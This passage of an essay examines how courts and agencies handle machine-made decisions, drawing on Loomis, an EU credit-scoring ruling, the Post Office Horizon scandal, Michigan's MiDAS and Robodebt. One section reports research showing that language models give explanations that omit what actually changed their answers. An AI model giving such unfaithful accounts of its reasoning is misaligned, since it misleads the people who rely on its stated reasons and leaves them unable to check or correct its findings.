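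The Houston ruling can be reconciled with *Loomis* because the case for letting the losing party test a machine's output is stronger the more the decision depends on that output. The Wisconsin court believed that the sentencing judge had given the score little or no weight. Smith thought no hearing officer in Houston could freely disregard the score that the district used to identify ineffective teachers.

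### A refused phone contract

European law gives people a more general right to an explanation, but only for decisions that machines make alone. The leading case began when an Austrian mobile phone company refused a woman, known as CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had rated her a poor risk. Dun & Bradstreet gave her some information about her score, which suggested that her credit was very good, but refused to say more, citing trade secrecy.

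In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that CK, the subject of an automated decision, was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. The court reasoned that people can't fully use their right to contest such a decision under Article 22 of the GDPR unless they understand the reasons for it.

The EU court also held that more disclosure is not always better. An expert in the Austrian case had wanted Dun & Bradstreet to hand over its formula, the value it gave CK for each factor, and a list of scores from the six months before and after hers. The court held that neither a complex formula alone nor a description of every step would be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. It suggested that the firm might instead tell CK how far different personal data would have changed the result. If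 she learned that a longer stay at her current address would have got her the contract, she could check whether the firm had the right date for her move.

However, an explanation like this is hard to verify. CK had already received information that did not match the real assessment, and a false statement about her address could be just as short and clear as a true one. The formula and other people's scores would have let an expert check the explanation. To address this, the court requires a firm claiming trade secrecy to give the disputed information to a regulator or court, which then decides how much the person may see. Austria could not adopt a blanket rule excluding trade secrets from disclosure.

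That is a better compromise than the one in *Loomis*, where the judges knew no more about the method than the defendant did. But CK still has to rely on a judge or regulator who may lack the expertise to examine a formula, and who doesn't know her circumstances as well as she does.

### The Post Office and the presumption that computers work

The British Post Office scandal is a clear example of what can happen when courts trust a computer system that the accused can't examine, although the system, Horizon, was ordinary accounting software rather than AI. When Horizon showed shortfalls in the accounts of local post offices, the Post Office treated them as theft or fraud by the subpostmasters who ran those offices. More than 900 subpostmasters were reportedly convicted on evidence from Horizon between 1999 and 2015 (Mayer Brown, 2025). Parliament quashed the convictions by a special Act in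 May 2024.

Until 2000, a prosecutor in England and Wales who relied on a computer record had to show that the computer was working properly. Parliament repealed that rule, and courts went back to presuming that a computer was working unless there was evidence that it wasn't, the Law Gazette explains. Subpostmasters needed evidence of a fault to rebut the presumption, but that evidence was in records held by the Post Office and its supplier, Fujitsu. They also lacked the technical and accounting skills to find faults themselves, according to Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age*.

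Seema Misra, who ran a post office in Surrey, went to prison in 2010 over a shortfall of about £74,000. She had a lawyer, an expert witness, a judge and a jury, but not full access to information about faults in Horizon, the Post Office's accounting software. Her trial was more thorough than any appeal a small claims court could offer, yet she was wrongly convicted.

It is hard to tell how much the presumption contributed to the convictions. Post Office Scandal's *Proposed amendment to legal presumption about the reliability of computers* says its author knows of no case in which anyone cited the presumption against a subpostmaster. When the Court of Appeal overturned 39 convictions in 2021, it criticised the Post Office for failing to investigate and disclose problems with Horizon. Although a different rule of evidence would not have forced the Post Office to be honest, it might have made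 prosecutors prove that Horizon worked. They would have struggled to do that without looking at the records of its faults.

Reform has been slow. The Ministry of Justice asked for views in *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025). In March 2026, Baroness Chakrabarti proposed an amendment to the Victims and Courts Bill that would have abolished the presumption. Her text, in Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026), would have allowed computer evidence if nobody challenged it, if nobody reasonably could, or if the court was reasonably satisfied that it was reliable. She withdrew the amendment after ministers indicated that they would rather change the rules of criminal procedure.

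The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee, which writes those rules, approved draft changes in May 2026, but only for ministers to discuss with members of the House of Lords. Its *1 May 2026 minutes* (2026) record its concern about the "potentially severe consequences" of requiring proof in every case that a computer worked. This is a fair objection to a blanket rule, since so many prosecutions use phone or payment records, but a weaker one to Chakrabarti's amendment, which required no proof when nobody challenged the evidence. During the debate, Lord Arbuthnot said that France, Germany and India are all stricter about computer evidence, and their criminal courts still function.

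The draft rules also seem meant to make people comply with existing law on computer evidence, not to abolish the presumption. They would not cover civil claims such as the tile dispute, although Arbuthnot asked the government to change the civil rules too (Parallel Parliament). Another member asked how someone harmed by a computer fault could make their case without proper access to the system, according to Westminster Brief, and that question will remain whichever rule Parliament adopts.

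A proposed Rule 707 for American federal courts would instead apply the reliability test for expert witnesses to some machine-generated evidence that a party presents without an expert. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Report to the Standing Committee* (May 2026) recommended no action for now, and the committee planned to study a revised version of the rule.

A court that defers to an AI's findings of fact makes much the same presumption as the English courts. The contractor loses unless he can show a clear error, which he may be unable to do without information that only the court or its supplier has.

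### Reasons that a language model writes

A language model can explain any finding in plain English, but this may not solve the problem of secrecy, because the explanation may not describe what led to the finding. If the contractor asks why he lost, the model can write three clear paragraphs about adhesive even if something else led to the finding. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it describes what actually led to the finding.

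In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues gave models multiple-choice questions after a series of examples in which the right answer was always "A". The models became more likely to choose A, even when it was wrong. Their explanations almost never mentioned the pattern and instead gave plausible arguments for the answer.

Newer models write out long reasoning before they answer, which could make it easier to see how they actually reached the answer. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic slipped hints about the answer into test questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, they checked whether the written reasoning mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning did so about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1's about 39%. Explanations that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so a detailed explanation may still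 omit what changed the answer. Both models are now old, and the rates may be different for current ones.

A model's written reasoning seems more reliable when the model can't reach the answer without it. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, repeated the experiment in 2025 with hints too complicated to use without working through them. The written reasoning then nearly always revealed that the model had used the hints. A court could therefore put somewhat more trust in a model's account of how it added up forty invoices than in its account of why it believed the customer. The model has to work through the invoices step by step, but it might decide whom to believe based on something irrelevant, such as the quality of a party's English.

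An unfaithful explanation can be worse for an appeal than no explanation. Suppose the model found against the contractor because his statement was badly written, but the explanation cites a blurred photograph. He may spend his appeal proving that the photograph is unclear and never raise the real reason, which would have been a strong ground of appeal. A deferential reviewer may then decide that the finding was still reasonable.

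### Looking inside the model

Researchers have tried to avoid this problem by studying a model's internal activity directly. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One part of the model estimated the total while another worked out the last digit. When they asked the model how it had done the sum, it described carrying the one, the method taught in school.

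The researchers said their method gave them a satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Those prompts were generally short, while a case file can run to hundreds of pages. By December 2026, tools could translate some of a model's internal activity into readable text, but they could not fully and dependably explain how a large model reached a particular finding. Such tools may help a developer notice that something is wrong. But if a court told the contractor that one had revealed the true reasons for his loss, it would be asking him to trust a second system he can't check.

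A simpler method is to change the file and run the case again. Suppose the court runs the model 20 times on the original file, and the model finds against the contractor 18 times. The court then removes the text message about the dishwasher and runs the model another 20 times, and it finds against him only 6 times. The message clearly made a difference, whatever the model's written reasons were. The EU court suggested this kind of explanation for CK.

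Running the case again may not reveal which evidence mattered. If two photographs show the same bare patch, removing either one may not change the finding, even though together they decided the case. Someone also has to think of the right change to test. Landau and colleagues argue that a system must be able to reproduce a decision when someone challenges it. A language model's answers can vary, so the court would have to report how often the result changed.

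### Juries and judges

Juries decide people's liberty without giving reasons, and nobody can directly observe how a judge reaches a conclusion. A judge may decide by instinct and then write an opinion to support the decision. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described asking shoppers to choose the best of four pairs of stockings, which were identical. People strongly favoured the pair on the far right but said they chose it for its quality. Nobody mentioned its position, and almost everyone denied that it could have mattered. Their explanations, like those of the models that favoured answer A, left out what had influenced the choice.

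If the law accepts decisions from human judges whose stated reasons may not reflect what caused them, it seems unfair to demand more from a machine. This comparison is a good answer to anyone who thinks a judge's reasons reliably record what caused the decision, but it is less convincing as an argument that explanations don't matter.

Written reasons are useful even if they were devised after the decision, because other people can check them against the evidence. If a judge writes that the photographs show adhesive under half of each tile, the contractor can look at the photographs. A model's reasons can be checked in the same way if they cite particular documents. They are useful as an argument for the finding, even if they are poor evidence of how the model reached it.

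This kind of checking won't expose a hidden bias if the evidence could reasonably support either side. People have hidden biases too. A model's biases could affect far more cases than one judge's, but a court can test for them by changing details in the case file and checking whether the model's finding changes.

Other safeguards partly make up for juries not giving reasons. Both sides see the evidence, a judge explains the law in open court, and several people have to agree. The European Court of Human Rights held in *Taxquet v. Belgium* (2010) that juries need not give reasons, but that the accused must still be able to understand the verdict. It ruled for Taxquet, who had been convicted of murder, because the questions put to the jury were too vague to show why it had convicted him. A jury's findings are also hard to appeal without reasons, and the jury that convicted Misra never had to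 explain why it trusted Horizon. Juries are therefore a poor model for a system that relies on appeals to correct its mistakes.

### When a fresh hearing is enough

A fresh hearing can make up for a missing explanation if the reviewer has enough evidence that doesn't come from the machine. In the tile dispute, the reviewer can examine the photographs, question the customer and have a tile lifted. The customer still has to prove her claim, so the contractor needs to know what she accuses him of and what evidence she submitted, but not the machine's reasons.

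A fresh hearing would have done much less for the Houston teachers, because the score was the evidence. No physical inspection could show whether a teacher deserved a −1.99 or a −2.01, although that difference could move her into another category. Misra's jury had a similar problem with the missing money. When a machine's output is the main evidence, a human who rehears the case still has to decide whether to trust it.

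A court could tell the two kinds of case apart by setting aside the machine's output and checking whether the remaining evidence is enough to decide the dispute. If it is, a prompt fresh hearing is an adequate substitute for an explanation. If little evidence remains, the loser needs a chance to test the system, with access to its inputs, its error rates on similar cases and how its output changes when the file is changed. An independent expert could examine anything secret under a duty of confidentiality. If the court can't arrange such testing, it should not treat the output as proof, and the party with the burden of proof should lose unless they have other evidence.

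If the customer has already had the floor relaid, the only evidence may be three blurred photographs and the machine's estimate of how much adhesive they show. A reviewer who can't confirm the estimate from the photographs should ask how accurate the machine is with photographs of that quality, and should find for the contractor if nobody knows.

Deferential review can't make up for a missing explanation the way a fresh hearing can, because the loser has to show what is wrong with the machine's finding. A court that won't explain its machine's findings therefore has a stronger duty to offer fresh hearings. Even if it offers them, it would need to investigate the machine's method to protect people who never appeal.

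## Whether people accept machine findings and use their appeals

A fresh hearing helps only people who ask for one, and most losing parties never do. Some of them accept the finding. Others think it is wrong but don't know how to appeal, can't afford to, or have given up. A court that looks only at its appeals can't tell these groups apart, and may take the small number of appeals as a sign that people trust the machine.

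### Why people accept losing

Psychologists have studied for about fifty years why people accept decisions that go against them. In the 1970s the psychologist John Thibaut and the law professor Laurens Walker had students take part in mock trials. In some trials a lawyer for each side presented its evidence, and in others an investigator working for the judge presented the evidence for both sides. Students generally thought the trials with a lawyer for each side were fairer, even when they lost. Thibaut and Walker explained that people want control over what the judge hears because it gives them some influence over the result.

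Tom Tyler, another psychologist, found that people also care about how officials treat them. For *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), he interviewed Chicago residents about their dealings with the police and courts. They judged the fairness of a process partly by the result, but also by whether they had a say and whether the official seemed neutral and treated them with respect. People who thought the authorities acted fairly also felt a stronger duty to obey the law.

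The contractor in the tile dispute might find a machine neutral, since it has never met the customer. Whether he feels he has had a say depends on how the system is designed, since a form with set options, like eBay's, gives him less chance to tell his story than a blank page would. It is harder to guess whether people can feel respected by software.

### The robot court experiments

In *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022) tested how people judge a machine by these standards. In September 2020 they recruited 1,710 adults, chosen to resemble the US population. Each read one story in which John Smith, a 25-year-old, lost. In one version, an online shop refused to refund him $2,500 for a camera with a smudged lens, and an arbitrator sided with the shop. In the others, a court denied him bail or gave him the maximum sentence for manslaughter.

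The researchers varied three things at random: whether a human or an algorithm decided, whether John got a hearing, and whether anyone could follow the reasoning on a flowchart. They described the human and the algorithm as equally skilled. Participants then rated the procedure's fairness from 1 to 7. In March 2021 the researchers repeated the experiment with 5,086 people, using only the bail story.

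| Change to the story | Effect on rating, 2020 | Effect on rating, 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| An algorithm decides instead of a human | −0.47 | −0.58 |
| John gets a hearing | +0.30 | +0.29 |
| People can follow the reasoning | +0.31 | +0.30 |

A hearing before an algorithm raised the rating about as much as a hearing before a human, so participants saw some point in talking to a machine. In the 2021 experiment, an algorithm that offered both a hearing and clear reasoning scored about the same as a human judge who offered neither. A human judge who offered both still scored higher than the algorithm.

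The camera story is the closest to the tile dispute, because it depended on what photographs showed. The human arbitrator scored about 3.6 for fairness and the algorithm about 3.2, both below the midpoint of the scale. In the sentencing story, the human scored about 5.0 and the algorithm about 4.4. People therefore rated an algorithm sending John to prison for fifteen years as fairer than a human arbitrator refusing him a refund. Chen and colleagues suggest that people may distrust private arbitration, but the stories differ in too many other ways to be sure. For example, John had admitted the robbery, but he might well have been right about the camera.

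The researchers also asked why people preferred the human. Doubts about the algorithm's accuracy explained about 29% of the gap in the bail story, and doubts about its thoroughness explained 27%. The belief that it understood John less well explained 12%, and the feeling that he had less of a voice explained only 2%. These estimates rest on assumptions that nobody can check, and they leave almost a third of the gap unexplained. If they are roughly right, a court could increase public acceptance more by publishing good evidence that its machine is accurate than by making the machine seem friendlier.

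Nobody in these experiments lost money, and the stories did not mention an appeal. The participants answered before most people had used a chatbot, so the gap may have changed since.

### What the offer of a human adds

Letting a human make the final decision seems to remove the gap in perceived fairness between human and AI decisions. Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, asked 7,651 people to rate the fairness of sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions made by a human, an algorithm, or a human who had seen an algorithm's recommendation. On average, people rated a human who had seen the recommendation as fair as a human deciding alone. The gap closed completely among White and conservative participants but only partly among Black liberals.

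According to NJB's *Mitigating the Judicial Human-AI Fairness Gap*, a summary of an earlier version, even a brief human review was enough. Some participants read about a brief review and others about a thorough one.

That experiment concerned a human who approves a decision before it takes effect. Yurrita Semperena (2025), in *Understanding Decision Subjects' Needs and Perceptions Towards Contestable AI Systems*, also tested appeals. She asked 267 people to judge how a bank had refused a loan to a customer called Kim. Some read that an employee checked the software's decision whenever the software had low confidence. Separately, each participant read that Kim could send more information and have the bank's system reconsider, that Kim could ask a new person to make a fresh decision, or that Kim could do neither.

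The chance to appeal clearly made the process seem fairer, but the employee's check made no detectable difference. People did not clearly prefer the new human to the second attempt by the same system, though with only about 90 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a modest preference. Older research described in *Fair and Responsible AI* found that people consider an appeal less fair when whoever made the first decision also decides the appeal. A later study in the same dissertation found that human involvement improved people's view of a decision. The evidence that people want some kind of appeal is therefore stronger than the evidence that it must go to a human.

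In a 2025 survey of the British public by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, most people said a clear way to appeal to a human would make them more comfortable with AI.

People may not accept afterwards what they chose beforehand. In an experiment reported in *Ruled by robots* (2024), more than 60% of participants chose an algorithm over a human to redistribute their earnings, but they then viewed human decisions more favourably. This challenges the view that the parties' agreement is enough, because two firms may sincerely agree to a machine and the loser may still resent the result.

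### Being content with a bad process

These studies measure whether a process seems fair, but people can be satisfied with one that gives them no good reason to accept its decisions.

In a 1990 experiment, the psychologists Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley gave students a work target. Some students could comment before the experimenters set the target, some only afterwards, when their comments could not change it, and some not at all. Those who commented beforehand thought the process fairest, followed by those who commented afterwards, then those who could not comment. A court could exploit this effect of late comments by letting a litigant talk for an hour to a machine that had already decided. Chen and colleagues acknowledge the danger in their 2022 article, and imagine long hearings that never change the outcome and soothing explanations that are untrue.

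The 2026 experiments raise the same worry about human review, which the researchers call "human-washing". If a glance from a judge satisfies people as much as a careful reading, a court that wants only public approval will provide only the glance. The participants had little way to tell the difference, because the short story they read didn't show how many mistakes the judge would catch. They would probably rate a judge who signs two hundred drafts a day the same as one who reads every file.

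People can also be unhappy with a good process. In the robot court stories, they rated the algorithm lower even though the researchers had described it as highly accurate. If a machine did make fewer mistakes than judges, low ratings alone would not justify keeping the judges, though they would be a reason to explain the evidence better and perhaps to introduce the machine slowly.

Perceived fairness still matters to a court, because people who think a finding is unfair may refuse to pay, and the court then has to spend money enforcing it. But perceived fairness is a poor measure of whether the findings are right. To find that out, somebody has to check a sample of them, including those nobody appealed. Michigan did this on a large scale, but only after its system had done a great deal of damage.

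### Michigan's unappealed fraud findings

The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) checked unemployment benefit claims for fraud. It compared figures that claimants and employers had reported, such as earnings and hours, and treated discrepancies as signs of fraud. It flagged 53,633 cases between late 2013 and mid-2015, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). The 93% error rate that Pasquale cites comes from the state's first review, which covered 22,427 of these cases and found no fraud in 20,965, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017).

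The state then reviewed 62,784 fraud findings against 49,910 people who had been penalized and had not appealed. It reversed 43,928 of the findings, or 70% (MIRS News Service), so a person's failure to appeal did not show that the finding was correct. The error rates given earlier come from this review: 85% for the 40,195 findings the computer made alone and 44% for the 22,589 that had gone to an investigator.

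People who appealed usually won. The state auditor found that only 8% of appeals ended with the fraud finding upheld, according to Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017). The published figures do not include the exact number of people who appealed. If the count of 53,633 covers the same computer-only findings as the later review, at most about a quarter of those findings were appealed, and at least seven in ten of the people the computer wrongly accused did not appeal.

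People falsely accused of fraud could still owe money, because someone can be overpaid through an honest mistake. Partway through the review, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) reported no overpayment in 5% of the reversed cases. The agency owed refunds in only 13%, partly because it had often not collected the penalty. A fraud finding still greatly increased what a person owed, because Michigan's fraud penalty was 400%, the highest in the country, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *'No remedy' for unemployed falsely accused by Michigan's fraud system*.

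Many people probably failed to appeal because they did not know about the accusation. MiDAS searched claims going back six years, so it accused people who had long since found work. A federal appeals court described the procedure in *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019). The agency sent a questionnaire, often to an online account that the person no longer used, and allowed ten days for a reply. If none came, the system could find fraud automatically. The person then had 30 days to appeal.

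A lawyer for the claimants told the Associated Press (2017) that, because of faulty notices, many people learned of the problem too late to respond. The state auditor also found that the agency had not given proper notice in 2014. Even people who received the notice might not have known what to argue. The auditor found that the agency needed to explain better why it was accusing them of fraud (FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016)).

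Winning an appeal did not always end the state's claims for money. Blanche Jackson successfully appealed a fraud finding, but the state continued to claim that she owed $4,000, according to Michigan Public's *Rep. Levin* (2016). Bridge Michigan describes another woman whose $614 tax refund the state had taken, although it had cleared her of fraud.

The agency could have found the fault without waiting for appeals. The system often accused people without all the information it needed, and agency records suggest that officials should have known this more than a year before they stopped using it unsupervised, according to Government Technology. But the agency had little financial reason to look, because the fund that received its penalties and interest had grown from $3.1 million to $102.5 million in four years.

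The agency stopped letting the computer decide alone in 2015, but the courts took much longer to provide a remedy. In 2017 the state settled a federal lawsuit by making permanent the changes it had introduced since 2015. In a separate case, *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*, the state argued that the claimants had sued too late. The Michigan Supreme Court held in 2019 that the filing period began when the state took their money, not when it sent the notice. In 2022 the court held that people could seek damages for due process violations, and the state agreed to pay $20 million.

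Staff must now review every accusation of fraud. That should help, but a lawyer told Bridge Michigan that people still called him daily about similar problems. In earlier cases that investigators had handled, 44% of the findings were wrong, so the new rule will help little if staff only confirm what the system has found.

### Robodebt and rulings that bind one case

In Australia, people appealed to a tribunal and won, but the government kept using the method the tribunal had rejected. Its Robodebt scheme, which began in 2015, used software to find people who had been overpaid benefits. The software did a simple calculation and was not AI. Benefits depended on what someone earned each fortnight, but the tax office had only their earnings for the year. The software divided the annual figure by 26 and treated the result as the person's earnings for every fortnight, unless they could prove otherwise,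 sometimes with payslips that were several years old.

Suppose a woman is out of work for half the year and claims benefits, then earns A$1,000 a fortnight for the other half. She correctly reports earning nothing while she is on benefits. The software spreads her A$13,000 over the whole year and calculates that she earned A$500 in each fortnight when she reported nothing. It then bills her for benefits she was entitled to. Every figure it used was accurate, so she could have checked all the inputs, as Loomis could, and found no mistake.

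She could appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal. This was a strong appeal by the standards of the tile dispute, because it was free and a human decided the case afresh. In 2017 several tribunal members rejected debts based on averaging. One, Terry Carney, did so in five cases, reasoning that the government had to prove a debt and that an average did not prove what anyone had earned in a particular fortnight.

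The government accepted these rulings in the individual cases but kept averaging everyone else's income. It could do so because a ruling at the tribunal's first level did not bind it in other cases. The tribunal did not publish those rulings, so the next person with the same problem would probably not have heard of them. An appeal would have gone to a level that published its decisions, but the government did not appeal. Later that year it did not renew Carney's appointment.

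Madeleine Masterton's 2019 lawsuit over her debt almost ended the same way, because the government reduced the debt to zero before a judge could rule. In a second case, brought by Deanna Amato, the government conceded in November 2019 that her debt was unlawful. When the Federal Court approved a class action settlement in 2021, it recorded that the government had wrongly claimed about A$1.7 billion from some 433,000 people. A royal commission called the scheme "crude and cruel" in 2023, and in 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million in compensation.

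A small claims court that used a machine could repeat this mistake without bad intentions. If ten contractors who laid slate won their appeals before ten different judges, each judge might see an isolated error, and nobody would notice that the machine misreads photographs of slate. The winners would have no reason to pursue the matter once they had their money back.

### How few people appeal

Low appeal rates are also common where humans make the first decision. The figures in *Mathews v. Eldridge* imply that only about 6% of people appealed to a hearing, although more than half of them won. KFF, an American health policy research group, found a similar pattern in Medicare Advantage, the private version of public health insurance for older people. In 2023, patients and doctors appealed 11.7% of refusals to approve treatment in advance, and insurers wholly or partly reversed 81.7% of the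 appealed refusals.

People with strong cases may be more likely to appeal, so these success rates are a poor guide to the cases of people who did not appeal. Michigan's review is more useful because it covered those people.

People also overestimate how readily they would challenge a decision. *Assessing and Suing an Algorithm* (Treyger, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) surveyed Americans about unfair decisions on jobs and unemployment benefits. Respondents judged an algorithm more harshly than a human who made the same decision, mainly because they thought it more likely to make mistakes and less open about its reasons. They were also slightly more likely to say they would take legal action against it. But to do so, a real claimant has to find the notice, understand it, gather evidence and meet the deadline, perhaps while looking for work.

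Fear can also stop people from appealing. Michigan dropped criminal charges against 186 people in the summer of 2017 (WKAR, 2017). Someone facing such a charge, or a 400% penalty, could reasonably worry that anything they wrote in an appeal would make things worse. A contractor who must pay the customer's legal costs if he loses faces a similar but milder deterrent.

In interviews for her dissertation, Yurrita Semperena asked people who had rented out their homes to imagine that a city's software had wrongly flagged them for illegal holiday letting. They thought it unfair to have to contest a false accusation at all. They wanted a human reviewer, and help from organisations and other people in the same position. A few said they would not have read the sheet explaining the system if the interview had not required it. All the participants had university degrees, so people with less education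 might find such an appeal even harder.

Chatbots may make appealing easier for people who know they have lost, but they can't help people who haven't seen the notice because it went to an account they no longer check.

### Getting help to people who don't appeal

The most useful change would be to make one successful appeal help everyone affected by the same fault. When a reviewer finds a fault in the method, rather than a slip in one file, the court or agency should have a fixed time either to appeal to a body whose ruling will bind it or to look for every case the fault could have affected. Meanwhile, it should stop collecting money in those cases. Under this rule, the Australian government could not have accepted Carney's rulings and then ignored the fault in other cases. The royal commission recommended the milder step of publishing first-level rulings that raise important points of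 law or policy.

Suppose the machine has found against 300 contractors, and 100 of those findings are wrong. If a fifth of the wronged contractors appeal, the other 80 get no help, however good the judges are. Reviewing all 300 cases would cover those 80 too. At half an hour per case, it would take one person 150 hours, or about four weeks.

Reversing an old finding is simplest when the state is the other party, because it can repay the money itself. In the tile dispute, a reversal means asking the customer to return $4,000 that she may have spent on a new floor. She did nothing wrong, and at some point she is entitled to treat the case as closed. A court could instead write to the affected contractors, give them a new chance to appeal if the original finding is less than a year old, and compensate them from public funds if it is older. Since the court chose the machine, it is fairer for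 the court to pay for a fault in it than for the customer to pay.

It can also be hard to decide which cases are similar. Robodebt used one formula, so anyone could list the people affected. A language model has no single rule to search for, and what looks like a mistake about slate might be a mistake about dark photographs. The court would have to rerun a range of old files with the suspected cause altered and see which findings changed.

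Some faults will never come up in an appeal. To find those, the court could pick 300 unappealed findings at random each year and have a person decide them from scratch. If 8% turned out to be wrong, the true rate would probably be between 5% and 11%. Michigan would have needed far fewer cases to discover that most of its findings were false.

Better notice would cost less than any of this. A court could send a letter and a text message as well as an email, state in the first line that a machine has decided the case and how much the person owes, and include a link that starts an appeal. The time limit should run from when the person receives the notice, and a failure to reply should not count as an admission. For a finding of fraud, or one that stops someone's income, an official could phone the person before it takes effect. If nobody can reach them, a human should look at the evidence anyway.

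Advice charities and trade unions could bring one appeal for a whole group, which would suit people who are afraid to appeal alone or have too little at stake to do so. It would also let a single judge see a mistake that was repeated across their cases.
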